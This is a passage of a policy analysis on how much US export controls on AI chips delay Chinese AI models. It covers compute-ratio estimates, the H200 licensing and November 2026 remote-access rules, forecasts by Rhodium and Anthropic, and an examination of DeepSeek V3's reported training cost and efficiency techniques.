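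American companies find it easier to raise such sums. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than ten times as much as all Chinese AI start-ups, according to Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. The two totals come from different datasets, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

Without controls, Chinese buyers would also have competed with American ones for a limited supply of chips, with no guarantee of early delivery. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

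There is less evidence on how talent and data affect the lag, and no one has published a credible estimate of how many months either adds. CSIS notes that DeepSeek's technical staff appear to have studied and trained almost entirely in China, and that the company had no uniquely important datasets apart from synthetic data (text that models generate). DeepSeek still came close to the frontier, though other Chinese laboratories complain of poor data.

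Chinese companies may also have different goals. Chan told Congress that they and their government care more about efficient models, wide adoption and robots than about building the most capable general model. He attributes this partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to scarce compute and capital, so the controls may have caused some of the difference in goals.

Low revenue can also be partly an effect of the controls. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, it nearly ran out of server capacity and paused new subscriptions, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. A company that turns customers away earns less and can buy fewer chips the following year. An analyst who treats low revenue as wholly separate from the controls will underestimate their effect.

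### A laboratory with free access to chips

Mistral, a French company, can buy any chip it can afford. In October 2026 it announced Large 4, its biggest model so far. The table gives scores on version 4.3.2 of Artificial Analysis's index. GPT-6 Astra's score comes from Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4*, and the others come from Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*.

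| Model | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | 53 |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | China | 46 |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | China | 45 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | China | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 39 |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | France | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | China | 36 |

Scores depend on the version of the test. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, the testing company's page on the French firm, gives the same preview a score of 25, evidently on a different version. Comparing that score with Xiaomi's 46 would make Mistral look misleadingly far behind.

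Large 4 is the best model from outside the United States and China, but several Chinese models beat it despite the export controls. Legal access to chips is therefore not enough to reach the frontier. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also occasionally produce a strong model, but newer American and Chinese models overtake it within weeks, according to Qubit's *Megérkezett a Le Chonk, vagyis a Dagi, az EU legjobb AI-modellje* (2026).

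But Mistral's result does not show that compute is unimportant, because Mistral used so little of it. Journal du Net reports that the company trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If each performs like a B200 or B300, together they are equivalent to 8,600 to 9,600 H100s. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told Reuters that this was a half to a third of what Chinese competitors use. If effective compute at the frontier grows thirteenfold a year, a gap of that size equals 3.2 to 5.1 months of growth. However, Stock has an interest in making his company look efficient, and he didn't say which competitors he meant.

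The comparison is even weaker evidence of how Chinese companies would have done without the controls. ByteDance and Alibaba have much larger businesses to draw on than Mistral, and a laboratory with their money and unrestricted access to chips might have done far better. Stock also said that scarce resources had forced his team to innovate, as people often say of Chinese laboratories under the controls. Evidently a lack of money can cause a shortage of chips even without export controls.

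### What the developers say

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said several times that getting chips is his greatest difficulty. "Money has never been the problem for us," he told an interviewer in 2024, according to AI Frontiers, and he said the problem was the bans on advanced chips. His claim deserves some weight, because saying that the controls hurt is unlikely to persuade Washington to lift them. But it also gives DeepSeek an excuse for trailing and a stronger case for help from the Chinese state.

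Liang's view of money has since changed. China AI Dispatch's *The Convert* cites a report in The Information that he decided to seek outside investors after seeing Anthropic's progress in April 2026 and realising how much compute lay behind it. His 2024 statement may have been true when DeepSeek was a small laboratory with a rich parent, but it no longer describes the company well.

Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent Cloud, said in 2025 that a shortage of advanced chips could slow the adoption of AI by limiting inference or making it more expensive. He was talking about serving customers, and his statement doesn't imply that Tencent's models were worse. Tencent also sells cloud computing, so it has a commercial reason to blame high prices on a shortage.

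Alibaba's chief executive plans to do more training on chips from T-Head, an Alibaba subsidiary. The plan shows how the company expects to adapt, but not how much the restrictions have delayed its models. Alibaba also benefits if customers trust T-Head's chips. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had a similar interest when he told President Xi in February 2025 that he was less worried about domestic chips. CSIS nevertheless advises taking Ren's predictions seriously.

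American executives have motives as well. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has claimed that China is "right behind us", which Blablová and Rahman dispute. The case for stopping Nvidia from selling to China weakens as China seems closer to making its own chips.

Decisions that lose a company revenue are better evidence of a compute shortage than interviews. DeepSeek limited access to its service after releasing R1, and Moonshot turned away subscribers who were willing to pay. Both were evidently short of inference compute. However, a sudden rush of customers can overwhelm a company in any country, and neither case shows that a shortage delayed the next model.

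### Three views and what each predicts

The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the controls are the main constraint on Chinese AI and that Huawei's low output is "evidence that the controls are working". If so, the lag should grow as Chinese laboratories wear out their older Nvidia chips, and large legal sales should shrink it. But the lag did not grow in 2025, when the October 2023 rule should have begun to affect new models. Smuggling, rented compute and distillation could plausibly have made up for the missing chips, but that would mean the controls were much weaker in practice than as written.

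CSIS starts from that concession. It holds that the controls have a real effect but leak, so they can slow China but not stop it. If so, the effect should depend on the details of each rule. A rule should change little while a good substitute remains on sale, and more, after a delay, once the government closes the gap. The history of the A800 and H800 fits this prediction well. But the view is hard to refute, because its holders can blame any disappointing result on a leak.

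Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. It cites smuggling, better algorithms that need fewer chips, and the growing importance of adopting AI across the economy. On this view, tighter rules should widen the lag only briefly, if at all. The nearly constant gap in index points since 2023 is consistent with that. But competitive Chinese models show only that the controls did not stop progress, which could still have been faster without them. Better algorithms also help American laboratories, so these gains don't necessarily offset China's shortage of chips.

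AI Frontiers argues that chip controls have done little to the quality of Chinese models but may have made it harder to serve them widely. This would explain both the short lag and the overloaded services. Media reports suggest that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may be idle, which is some evidence against a general shortage. But many of those chips are in badly run, medium-sized data centres, where they are little help to a laboratory that needs one large cluster.

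Under the first two views, better enforcement would lengthen the lag, whereas the Chatham House view is that developers would adapt each time. The evidence so far best fits the view that the controls are leaky, though their effect on model quality could still be close to zero.

### From chips not bought to months

No study has cleanly separated the delay caused by export controls from the rest of the lag. China is a single case, and no similar country had the same companies and money without the controls. The delay can still be estimated as a range, using assumptions about how much compute Chinese developers would otherwise have had.

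Let *R* be the actual ratio of American to Chinese training compute, and *R*₀ the ratio without controls. If Chinese developers would have got the same extra output from each chip either way (the factor *m*), then *m* cancels when one lag is subtracted from the other:

policy-caused delay in months = 12 × ln(*R*/*R*₀) ÷ ln(*g*),

where *g* is again the yearly growth in the leader's effective compute. The estimates below keep *R* = 16 and *g* = 13, at which halving the ratio is worth 3.2 months.

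But Chinese laboratories with more chips would probably distil less, so the table also shows the delay assuming that *m* would have been 3 without the controls. Each assumption about spending includes the assumption that both countries would have bought the same chips at the same prices and used the same share of them for training.

| What Chinese developers would have had without controls | *R*₀ | Delay if *m* stays at 4 | Delay if *m* falls to 3 |
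|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in line with spending of $70 billion a year | 11 | 1.8 months | 0.4 months |
| Twice their present training compute | 8 | 3.2 months | 1.9 months |
| Chips in line with spending of $139 billion a year | 5.8 | 4.7 months | 3.4 months |
| Chips in line with spending of $200 billion a year | 4 | 6.5 months | 5.1 months |

The $70 billion is a Goldman Sachs forecast for 2026, reported by Bamboo Works. It covers only the leading Chinese internet companies, so the first row is probably too low. The $139 billion is Rhodium's estimate for the whole country. The last row shows what would happen if Chinese companies were already spending roughly what Rhodium expects them to spend in 2027. At *m* = 4, that spending would remove the entire lag, so none of the lag would be due to the head start or any other cause, which is hard to believe.

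Without the controls, Alibaba and Tencent would probably have bought more good chips in 2024 and 2025. But the controls are a large part of the reason the Chinese state invests in domestic chips, so it might have invested less without them, and some of the Huawei chips that Chinese developers now use would never have existed. Government-backed investors supply 47 per cent of the investment in Chinese chips and servers, by Rhodium's estimate in 凤凰网.

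ChinaTalk estimates that China's known workloads need about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which is close to the supply at the time. But companies plan their work around the chips they have, so a count of existing workloads leaves out the experiments and services they gave up. We therefore can't tell from this estimate how many more chips Chinese companies would have bought if more had been available.

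The estimate also depends on where China's extra chips would have come from. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If China's share had been 20 per cent and American buyers had lost the difference, the ratio of American to Chinese additions would have fallen from 7.2 to 3.1, a factor of 2.3. Doubling China's compute would then shorten the lag by 3.9 months instead of 3.2.

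The most important assumption is that *R* is 16. If the ratio of all compute, 7.2, is the right measure, moving to the spending ratio of 5.8 shortens the lag by only one month, because Chinese companies already have about as much compute, relative to American ones, as their spending would suggest. On these figures, most of the harm from the controls comes from the kind of compute they leave China with, which includes many small clusters and chips that are awkward to train on. If Chinese laboratories can work around those problems, the effect of the controls is probably small.

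The growth rate matters less. At *g* = 30 the 4.7 months in the third row becomes 3.6.

One to five months is therefore a defensible estimate of the delay caused by the controls, and three months, about half of the observed lag, is a reasonable working figure. Records of Chinese companies' outstanding Nvidia orders when each ban took effect would narrow the range most, since they would show how many chips those companies were ready to pay for.

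## Predicting the delay from a change in the rules

Forecasting the effect of one new rule is easier than estimating the effect of all the controls since 2022, because the forecast starts from the compute Chinese developers have today. An analyst has to estimate how much compute the rule adds or removes, how many months of compute growth that equals, and how much of the delay in compute carries over to the models.

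The formula that turned a compute gap into months also works for a country's stock of chips. If a rule cuts the stock from *A* to *B*, and the stock grows by a factor *k* each year, then

compute delay in months = 12 × ln(*A*/*B*) ÷ ln(*k*).

In its October forecast, IFP projected that China's total stock would rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, so *k*, the annual growth factor, is about 1.9. At that rate, a rule that halved the stock would set China back 13 months in compute. A rule that added chips would give a negative delay, meaning China would reach a given level of compute sooner.

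### What H200 sales could have done, and what they did

The day before President Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated how much AI compute the United States and China would each gain from chips made in 2026. With no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China. With unlimited H200 exports, it would gain 1.3 to 4.0 times as much if everyone calculated with 8-bit numbers, or 2.1 to 6.7 times as much if American developers made full use of a faster 4-bit mode that Nvidia's newer chips have and the H200 lacks.

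The ranges are wide because IFP varied its assumptions about how much Chinese companies would want to buy and whether Nvidia would make the H200s in place of better chips for Americans. Both kinds of chip need the same scarce memory and packaging. IFP also assumed that the Chinese state would provide up to $15 billion in subsidies. An H200 cluster gives about 70 per cent as much training compute per dollar as one built from Nvidia's B300s, so a Chinese laboratory could match an American cluster by spending roughly 50 per cent more.

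The table shows roughly how the ratio depends on the number of chips sold. It assumes that American buyers get 17 million H100-equivalents in 2026 regardless of exports, which is IFP's estimate of American production, and that the ratio without exports is 21.

| H200s reaching Chinese developers in 2026 | China's new compute (millions of H100-equivalents) | US to China |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 21 |
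| 20,000, the August deliveries | 0.83 | 20 |
| 620,000, adding those held in Hong Kong | 1.43 | 12 |
| 2 million | 2.81 | 6 |
| 3.4 million | 4.21 | 4 |

IFP's own scenarios include some smuggled chips, so they would need somewhat fewer H200s to reach the same ratios.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, the January 2026 licensing rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the government takes a 25 per cent fee. AMD's MI325X, the other chip the president named, has a TPP of 20,919. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also limits shipments to China to half the volume sold in the United States.

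The licences allowed ByteDance and Tencent ten times as many chips as they received. At a growth rate of 1.9, the 20,000 chips that arrived add as much compute as China gains in two and a half days. The 600,000 in Hong Kong would add as much as it gains in 2.3 months.

IFP had expected Chinese companies to buy in volume because China made nothing comparable and Beijing had not restricted the H200. It was right that the companies wanted the chips. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, ChinaTalk reports, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Beijing, however, has in effect blocked imports to help domestic chipmakers, according to Hindustan Times. IFP's scenarios were conditional on exports happening, so the outcome doesn't refute them, but anyone who had used the unlimited scenario as a forecast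 would have overestimated exports by millions of chips. Predicting the effect of a looser American rule also requires predicting what the Chinese government will do.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule on rented compute has the opposite effect, which Beijing cannot cancel by refusing deliveries. The licence requirement applies once a foreign data centre gives companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), which quotes the rule at length, calculates that this equals 758 H100s, 334 B200s or five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The abandoned diffusion rule would have let each customer buy more than twice as much every year without a licence.

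The threshold applies to the combined access of all the restricted companies at a site, so two Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would together exceed it. BIS also adds up "linked" data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. The rule also covers a customer that rents compute to train or supply models for Chinese companies, as the law firm Jones Day explains in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

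The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, but the rule makes it hard for suppliers to claim ignorance. They must collect the data centre's checks on its customers and their owners. If the data centre refuses to provide them, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use. The licence requirement also applies to chips already abroad. An operator needs a licence to switch installed chips from, say, a Japanese customer to a Chinese one.

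Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says BIS will decide applications case by case.

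The rule exempts compute used only for a "commercial recommender system", which it defines, as quoted by WilmerHale, as a tool "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content. TikTok's video feed is an obvious example. The exemption doesn't cover systems that generate new content, and the supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS.

The rule's text doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them haven't been exported. A Chinese company could apparently rent a large cluster in Virginia without a licence, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. An American company can import chips for its data centre in Malaysia without the new licence that the rule requires for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it still needs a licence to rent them to Chinese companies above the threshold.

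The rule's legal basis is disputed. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already required a licence to supply a data centre if a Chinese company used more than half of the centre's compute, and it invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. But in May, BIS (2026) had told legitimate data-centre operators that they did not have to stop their existing operations. It had also supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access. That bill has not passed, and WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule without it. A successful court challenge could therefore remove much of the effect that forecasters expect.

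### How ChinaTalk gets six months

ChinaTalk's article *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* compares two projections of the compute available to Chinese companies, one with the rule and one without, and reports the delay between them. Although the title refers to AI lead, the model measures only compute.

The model counts only compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips, and a third of that compute is rented. There is some direct evidence that laboratories use rented chips for their best models. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. These laboratories could only have rented or smuggled the chips.

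The most important input is the rule's reach, the share of rented compute that it actually stops. Reach accounts for about half of the spread in the model's results. Each additional 10 percentage points of reach increases the delay at the end of 2028 by slightly more than a month.

If the delay grows in proportion to the share of rented compute that the rule stops, at 1.1 months for every 10 percentage points, then stopping all of it would cause a delay of 11 months. The headline delay of six months would require stopping about 55 per cent. The headline figure therefore seems to imply that a little under half of the rented compute remains available, through licences, exemptions or evasion.

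The simple formula gives a delay of 7.6 months for removing a third of the stock at a growth rate of 1.9. The eleven-month delay is probably longer because a ban on rentals also stops Chinese companies from renting more chips later.

In IFP's October forecast, China's rented compute rises from 1.0 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents in a year, while its total rises from 4.6 million to 8.8 million. Without rentals, the total would rise from 3.6 million to 6.0 million, a factor of 1.67 instead of 1.9. At that rate, China would need 5.8 months to get from 3.6 million to 4.6 million, and nine months to get from 6.0 million to 8.8 million. The delay would grow by more than three months in a year without any change in the rule, so a forecast of the delay should always give a date.

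### From delayed chips to delayed models

A delay in compute causes a shorter delay in capability, because better algorithms keep raising what the remaining chips can do. The next table, which is an illustration rather than a forecast, assumes that each year the stock of chips grows 1.9-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 5.7-fold a year (1.9 × 3).

| Share of compute lost | Compute delay | Capability delay |
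|---|---|---|
| A fifth | 4.2 months | 1.5 months |
| A third | 7.6 months | 2.8 months |

The same loss of chips delays model capability by less than half as much as it delays compute. By this conversion, ChinaTalk's six months of compute delay would be about 2.2 months of capability delay. ChinaTalk also says the capability gap is probably narrower than the compute gap, partly because of distillation. Adding its six months to the observed lag of about six months, or subtracting them from it, would mix compute delay with capability delay.

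The true capability delay could be shorter than the table suggests, because laboratories can move chips from customers and minor projects to their most important training runs. A laboratory that loses a third of its compute could then reduce its best model's training by much less than a third. The delay could also be longer, because a laboratory with fewer chips can test fewer ideas for improving its algorithms. If losing a third of its compute slowed a laboratory's algorithmic progress from threefold to 2.5-fold a year, the laboratory would fall about 1.3 months further behind in the first year alone.

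The loss also won't affect all Chinese companies equally. Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips and first claim on the best domestic ones. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai have neither, and they need to keep releasing models to raise money. Several of the best Chinese models of 2026 came from these smaller companies. If they stall, how far the best Chinese model lags will depend on whether Alibaba or ByteDance can take their place.

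### What decides the rule's effect

ChinaTalk makes reach depend on the rule's legal scope, the share of licences BIS approves, and leakage. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

reach = scope × (1 − share approved) × (1 − leakage).

The inputs in the table are invented to show how quickly small exceptions add up. The delays are calculated at 1.1 months for every 10 points of reach.

| Enforcement | Scope | Approved | Leakage | Reach | Compute delay, end of 2028 |
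|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 5% | 10% | 81% | 9 months |
| Moderate | 95% | 20% | 30% | 53% | 6 months |
| Weak | 60% | 30% | 40% | 25% | 3 months |

On paper the rule covers almost all of the large rented clusters that researchers can see, because they are above the threshold. The recommender exemption could shrink that coverage considerably. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, earns 69 per cent of its revenue from an unnamed technology company with a popular short-video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. If BIS accepts that most of this compute only ranks videos, a large part of the rented stock stays available. The export-control analyst Chris McGuire warned that a broad reading would create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". If ByteDance really used those chips only for recommendations, the exemption wouldn't matter, because the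 chips were never training frontier models, but ChinaTalk's count of frontier compute would then be too high.

Approvals are almost impossible to predict. BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year and hasn't said what it will consider when deciding them. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, but the Commerce Department has to enforce it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has been accused of stalling earlier action against chip diversion. For new chips, at least, slow decisions can have the same effect as denials, because a supplier can't ship them while it waits for an answer.

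Leakage depends partly on geography. About 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites with Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor, so inspectors could check most of it in a few visits. Untracked compute is presumably more scattered. Intermediaries have hidden Chinese users before. The Singapore company Megaspeed, which is under criminal investigation in the United States, reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* notes that Washington put it and six other South-East Asian entities on a trade blacklist in late November.

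Compute that the rule stops may not be a net loss to China, because Chinese companies will look for substitutes. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told Hindustan Times that middlemen might lease capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The H200s in Hong Kong are a larger and quicker source. They equal about half of the compute that Chinese companies rent, and Beijing could release them at any time. Releasing them would weaken its campaign for domestic chips, but a severe shortage would make that easier to accept.

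Domestic chips will take longer to help. UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent last year. But their market share can also rise because imports collapse, so the forecast doesn't show that Chinese factories will replace the lost compute.

Part of the rule may even slow them down, because it makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause some shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. ChinaTalk's model leaves this effect out, so its estimate for the whole rule may be too low.

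### Early signs

Chinese executives expect the restrictions to hurt their companies. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the restrictions would slow the training of its Hunyuan models and delay updates. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company's shortage of compute could get worse over the next two years. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek is training its next flagship models on Huawei chips. It also quotes Zhang Yi of the research firm iiMedia, who expects "significant and relatively acute pressure" in the short term.

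Oracle's cancelled lease to Tencent is the most concrete loss so far. If all 100,000 chips were H100s or H200s, they would equal about 8 per cent of the compute that Chinese companies rent, and if they were B200s, 19 per cent. But Oracle cancelled in early November, after American officials had expressed concern and before BIS issued the rule, so the loss was an effect of informal pressure rather than the rule. Any loss of the 1.12 million H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba wanted abroad would not be an effect of the rule either, because the buyers were Chinese companies and BIS could already refuse them under rules from 2023.

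None of these signs measures a lag. Existing data centres can keep serving Chinese customers until February while they apply for licences, and any model released this winter finished most of its training before the rule. Lau's remarks are a forecast about one company, and he didn't say how long the delays would be. American laboratories tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time as the rule, so either change could explain a slow year for Chinese models in 2027. Companies that lose access to chips they already use may fall behind sooner than companies that can't get new ones, so the first effects could appear within a few months of February. A convincing measurement would still need several releases from several laboratories.

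Watching the Johor data centres would help show whether the rule is working. If their Chinese tenants leave and other customers take over the chips, it is working as intended. If power use and tenants stay the same after February, either BIS has granted licences or somebody is ignoring the rule.

### Rhodium's two paths to 2030

Rhodium Group looks further ahead and compares two policies. In the first, President Trump makes deals with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In the second, the United States strictly enforces the rules on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives Rhodium's ratios of the compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese firms. The last row converts the difference between the policies into months of capability, using the thirteenfold yearly growth in effective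 compute from the earlier estimates.

| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production disappoints | 2030, if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |
| Extra delay from enforcement | 2.5 months | 5.7 months | 2.4 months |

The conversion for 2030 is rough because nobody knows how fast effective compute will be growing by then. The comparison between the columns is more reliable, and it shows that Chinese production matters about as much as American policy. Under strict enforcement, the ratio is 5 if Chinese production succeeds and 17 if it disappoints, a difference that matches the biggest effect of enforcement. The controls on chip-making equipment could therefore determine how much the chip controls achieve in 2030.

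Both scenarios assume that the government stops smuggling and unregulated rentals. Rhodium thinks a muddle between the two policies is most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influence in the White House will keep the United States from committing to either. The gain from enforcement would then be smaller than the table shows.

### Anthropic's lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) makes the most ambitious forecast. It argues that if the United States and its allies close the loopholes in the controls and stop large-scale distillation, "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories for customers and chips, so both measures would help its business, which is a reason to check the numbers but not to dismiss the argument.

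The lower end is plausible. According to a study Anthropic cites, the United States will have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it strengthens the restrictions. At thirteenfold yearly growth, and if China gains nothing from distillation, a ratio of 11 gives a lag of 11.2 months, and IFP's ratio of 16 gives 13 months.

The upper end, a 24-month lag, requires a compute ratio of 169 at the same growth rate, ten times the ratio in Rhodium's strictest scenario for 2030. A ratio of 16 would be enough if growth in effective compute slowed to about fourfold a year. But Anthropic expects progress to speed up, and faster growth shortens the lag that a given ratio produces. If Anthropic is right, a two-year lead would be harder to reach, other things being equal.

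Anthropic would answer that other things won't be equal. It argues that as AI systems do more of the research that improves AI, the country with more compute will also discover better algorithms, and its advantage will compound. In the formula, *m* would then fall below 1, because American developers would get more from each chip than Chinese developers do. With a ratio of 16, *m* would have to fall to about 0.1 to produce a two-year lag. This would happen only if Chinese laboratories, which have so far copied American methods quickly, could no longer do so. According to Rhodium Group, the central disagreement behind the debate on controls is whether AI that builds its own successors would give the leader a decisive advantage or whether its effects would spread gradually.

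There is also little time left for the lag to grow. It can't grow by more than one month per month, even if the follower makes no progress. A six-month lag in December 2026 could therefore reach at most 19 months by the beginning of 2028. For it to reach 24 months by the end of 2028, Chinese developers would have to take two years to make the progress that American ones made in the second half of 2026. For it to reach 12 months by the same date, they would have to advance at three-quarters of the recent American pace. Stricter enforcement and better defences against distillation might together slow them that much.

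## Examining an efficiency shock: DeepSeek in 2024 and 2025

Forecasts of an export control's effect assume that algorithms improve at a fairly steady rate. In January 2025 many investors concluded that the rate had jumped and that AI would need far fewer chips than expected. DeepSeek had released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024, and on 20 January it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. A week later its app overtook ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Nvidia's market value fell by more than $600 billion, or about 17 per cent, in a day, though the share price soon recovered most of the loss, according to CSIS.

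Newer models overtook both long ago, but DeepSeek published enough about them for outsiders to check the claim in detail.

### What the $5.6 million covers

The claim began with a table in DeepSeek's own paper, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Training V3 took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, and DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million.

Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training, which turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, took 5,000.

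DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, so the rent is hypothetical. At $3 per GPU-hour, the same run would cost $8.4 million. The rent covers part of the hardware's price, but only for the hours of the final run. The paper states that its cost figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. Comparing that figure with the billions that American companies spend meant comparing one training run with the budgets of whole companies.

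DeepSeek hasn't disclosed what its experiments cost. Final training runs used less than half of the research and development compute at each of three companies that Epoch AI studied, including MiniMax and Z.ai. If the same was true of DeepSeek, the compute behind V3 cost more than $11 million at the same rental price. That figure excludes staff. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at DeepSeek earn roughly $100,000 to $200,000 a year, so a hundred of them would cost two to four times as much each year as the final run.

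In post-training, DeepSeek taught V3 to reason by training it on the outputs of a model from the R1 series, which it had not yet released. The 5,000 hours are also very unlikely to include the computing time used to make that model.

Outside estimates put the cost of DeepSeek's hardware far above that of the training run, which used 2,048 chips. CSIS cites a SemiAnalysis estimate, based on anonymous industry sources, of at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 older A100s, shared with DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer. SemiAnalysis estimated that the servers cost $1.63 billion.

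The press often shortened the estimate to "50,000 Hopper chips", after the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. Because an H20 does only 0.15 times as much arithmetic as an H100, those chips equal

10,000 + 10,000 + 30,000 × 0.15 = 24,500 H100-equivalents,

about half the headline number. Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, estimated that the American company xAI's Colossus cluster was two to three times as large as DeepSeek's fleet. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, was counting chips. If Colossus consisted of H100s, it had four to six times as much compute.

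### How large the run was, and compared with what

Multiplying the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each token) by the number of training tokens and then by six gives a good estimate of the operations in a training run. The six consists of two operations to make each prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about

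6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The operation count also provides a check on the reported hours. Dividing it by 2.664 million chip-hours gives 343 trillion operations a second per chip. Epoch AI puts that at about 23 per cent of the H800's top speed with 8-bit numbers, assuming the slower of the chip's two versions. DeepSeek's engineers say they used the faster version, which would make it 17 per cent. Either rate is easily achievable, so 2,048 chips could have done the work in the 54 days that the reported hours imply. A rate near 100 per cent would have suggested that DeepSeek used more chips than it reported.

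Many people compared V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the best open-weight models, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, or 11.5 times as many as V3. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* says the numbers "made Meta look wasteful with GPUs". V3 also did better than Llama on most tests, so the saving was real. But the ratio compares DeepSeek's methods with Meta's, and Meta had chosen a design that needed a lot of computation to train. Llama uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, although researchers had known for years how to avoid that.

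The choice of baseline greatly changes the result. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, gives the training compute per token for four models.

| Model | Billions of operations per token | Relative to V3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 155 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 250 | 1 |
| Alibaba's Qwen 72B | 394 | 1.6 |
| Meta's Llama 405B | 2,448 | 9.8 |

(V3's figure is a little above 6 × 37 = 222 because it includes the work of relating each token to those before it.)

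V3 used about a third less compute per token than Qwen and 90 per cent less than Llama. The table doesn't include how capable the models are or how much text each was trained on, so it isn't enough to determine which comparison is fairer. The fairest comparison would be with the most efficient earlier model of similar ability. American companies probably had that model, but they don't publish their training compute.

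### Where the savings came from

Some of DeepSeek's techniques reduced the number of operations, and others made each operation faster or reduced the memory it needed. An estimate of total operations captures only the first kind of saving.

V3 uses a mixture of experts to reduce the number of operations needed to process each token. Most of its 671 billion parameters are in small sub-networks called experts. In most layers, a router scores 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the best eight, plus one expert that every token uses. The model can therefore store a great deal of knowledge while using only 5.5 per cent of its parameters for each token. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold them become overloaded while others sit idle. DeepSeek corrected this during training by slightly lowering the scores of busy experts and raising those of idle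 ones.

Multi-head latent attention mostly makes the finished model cheaper to run, by compressing its record of the text it has already processed. This record takes 70 kilobytes per token in V3 and 516 kilobytes in Llama 405B, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 7 gigabytes in V3 and 52 gigabytes in Llama. A chip can therefore serve more users at once, or produce more of the long answers that reasoning models learn from.

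DeepSeek also did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles a chip's speed. Using fewer bits increases rounding errors, and one unusually large value can stretch the scale so far that the small values around it lose nearly all their precision. To limit these errors, DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale and regularly moved running totals into a more precise format. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the error with 16-bit training.

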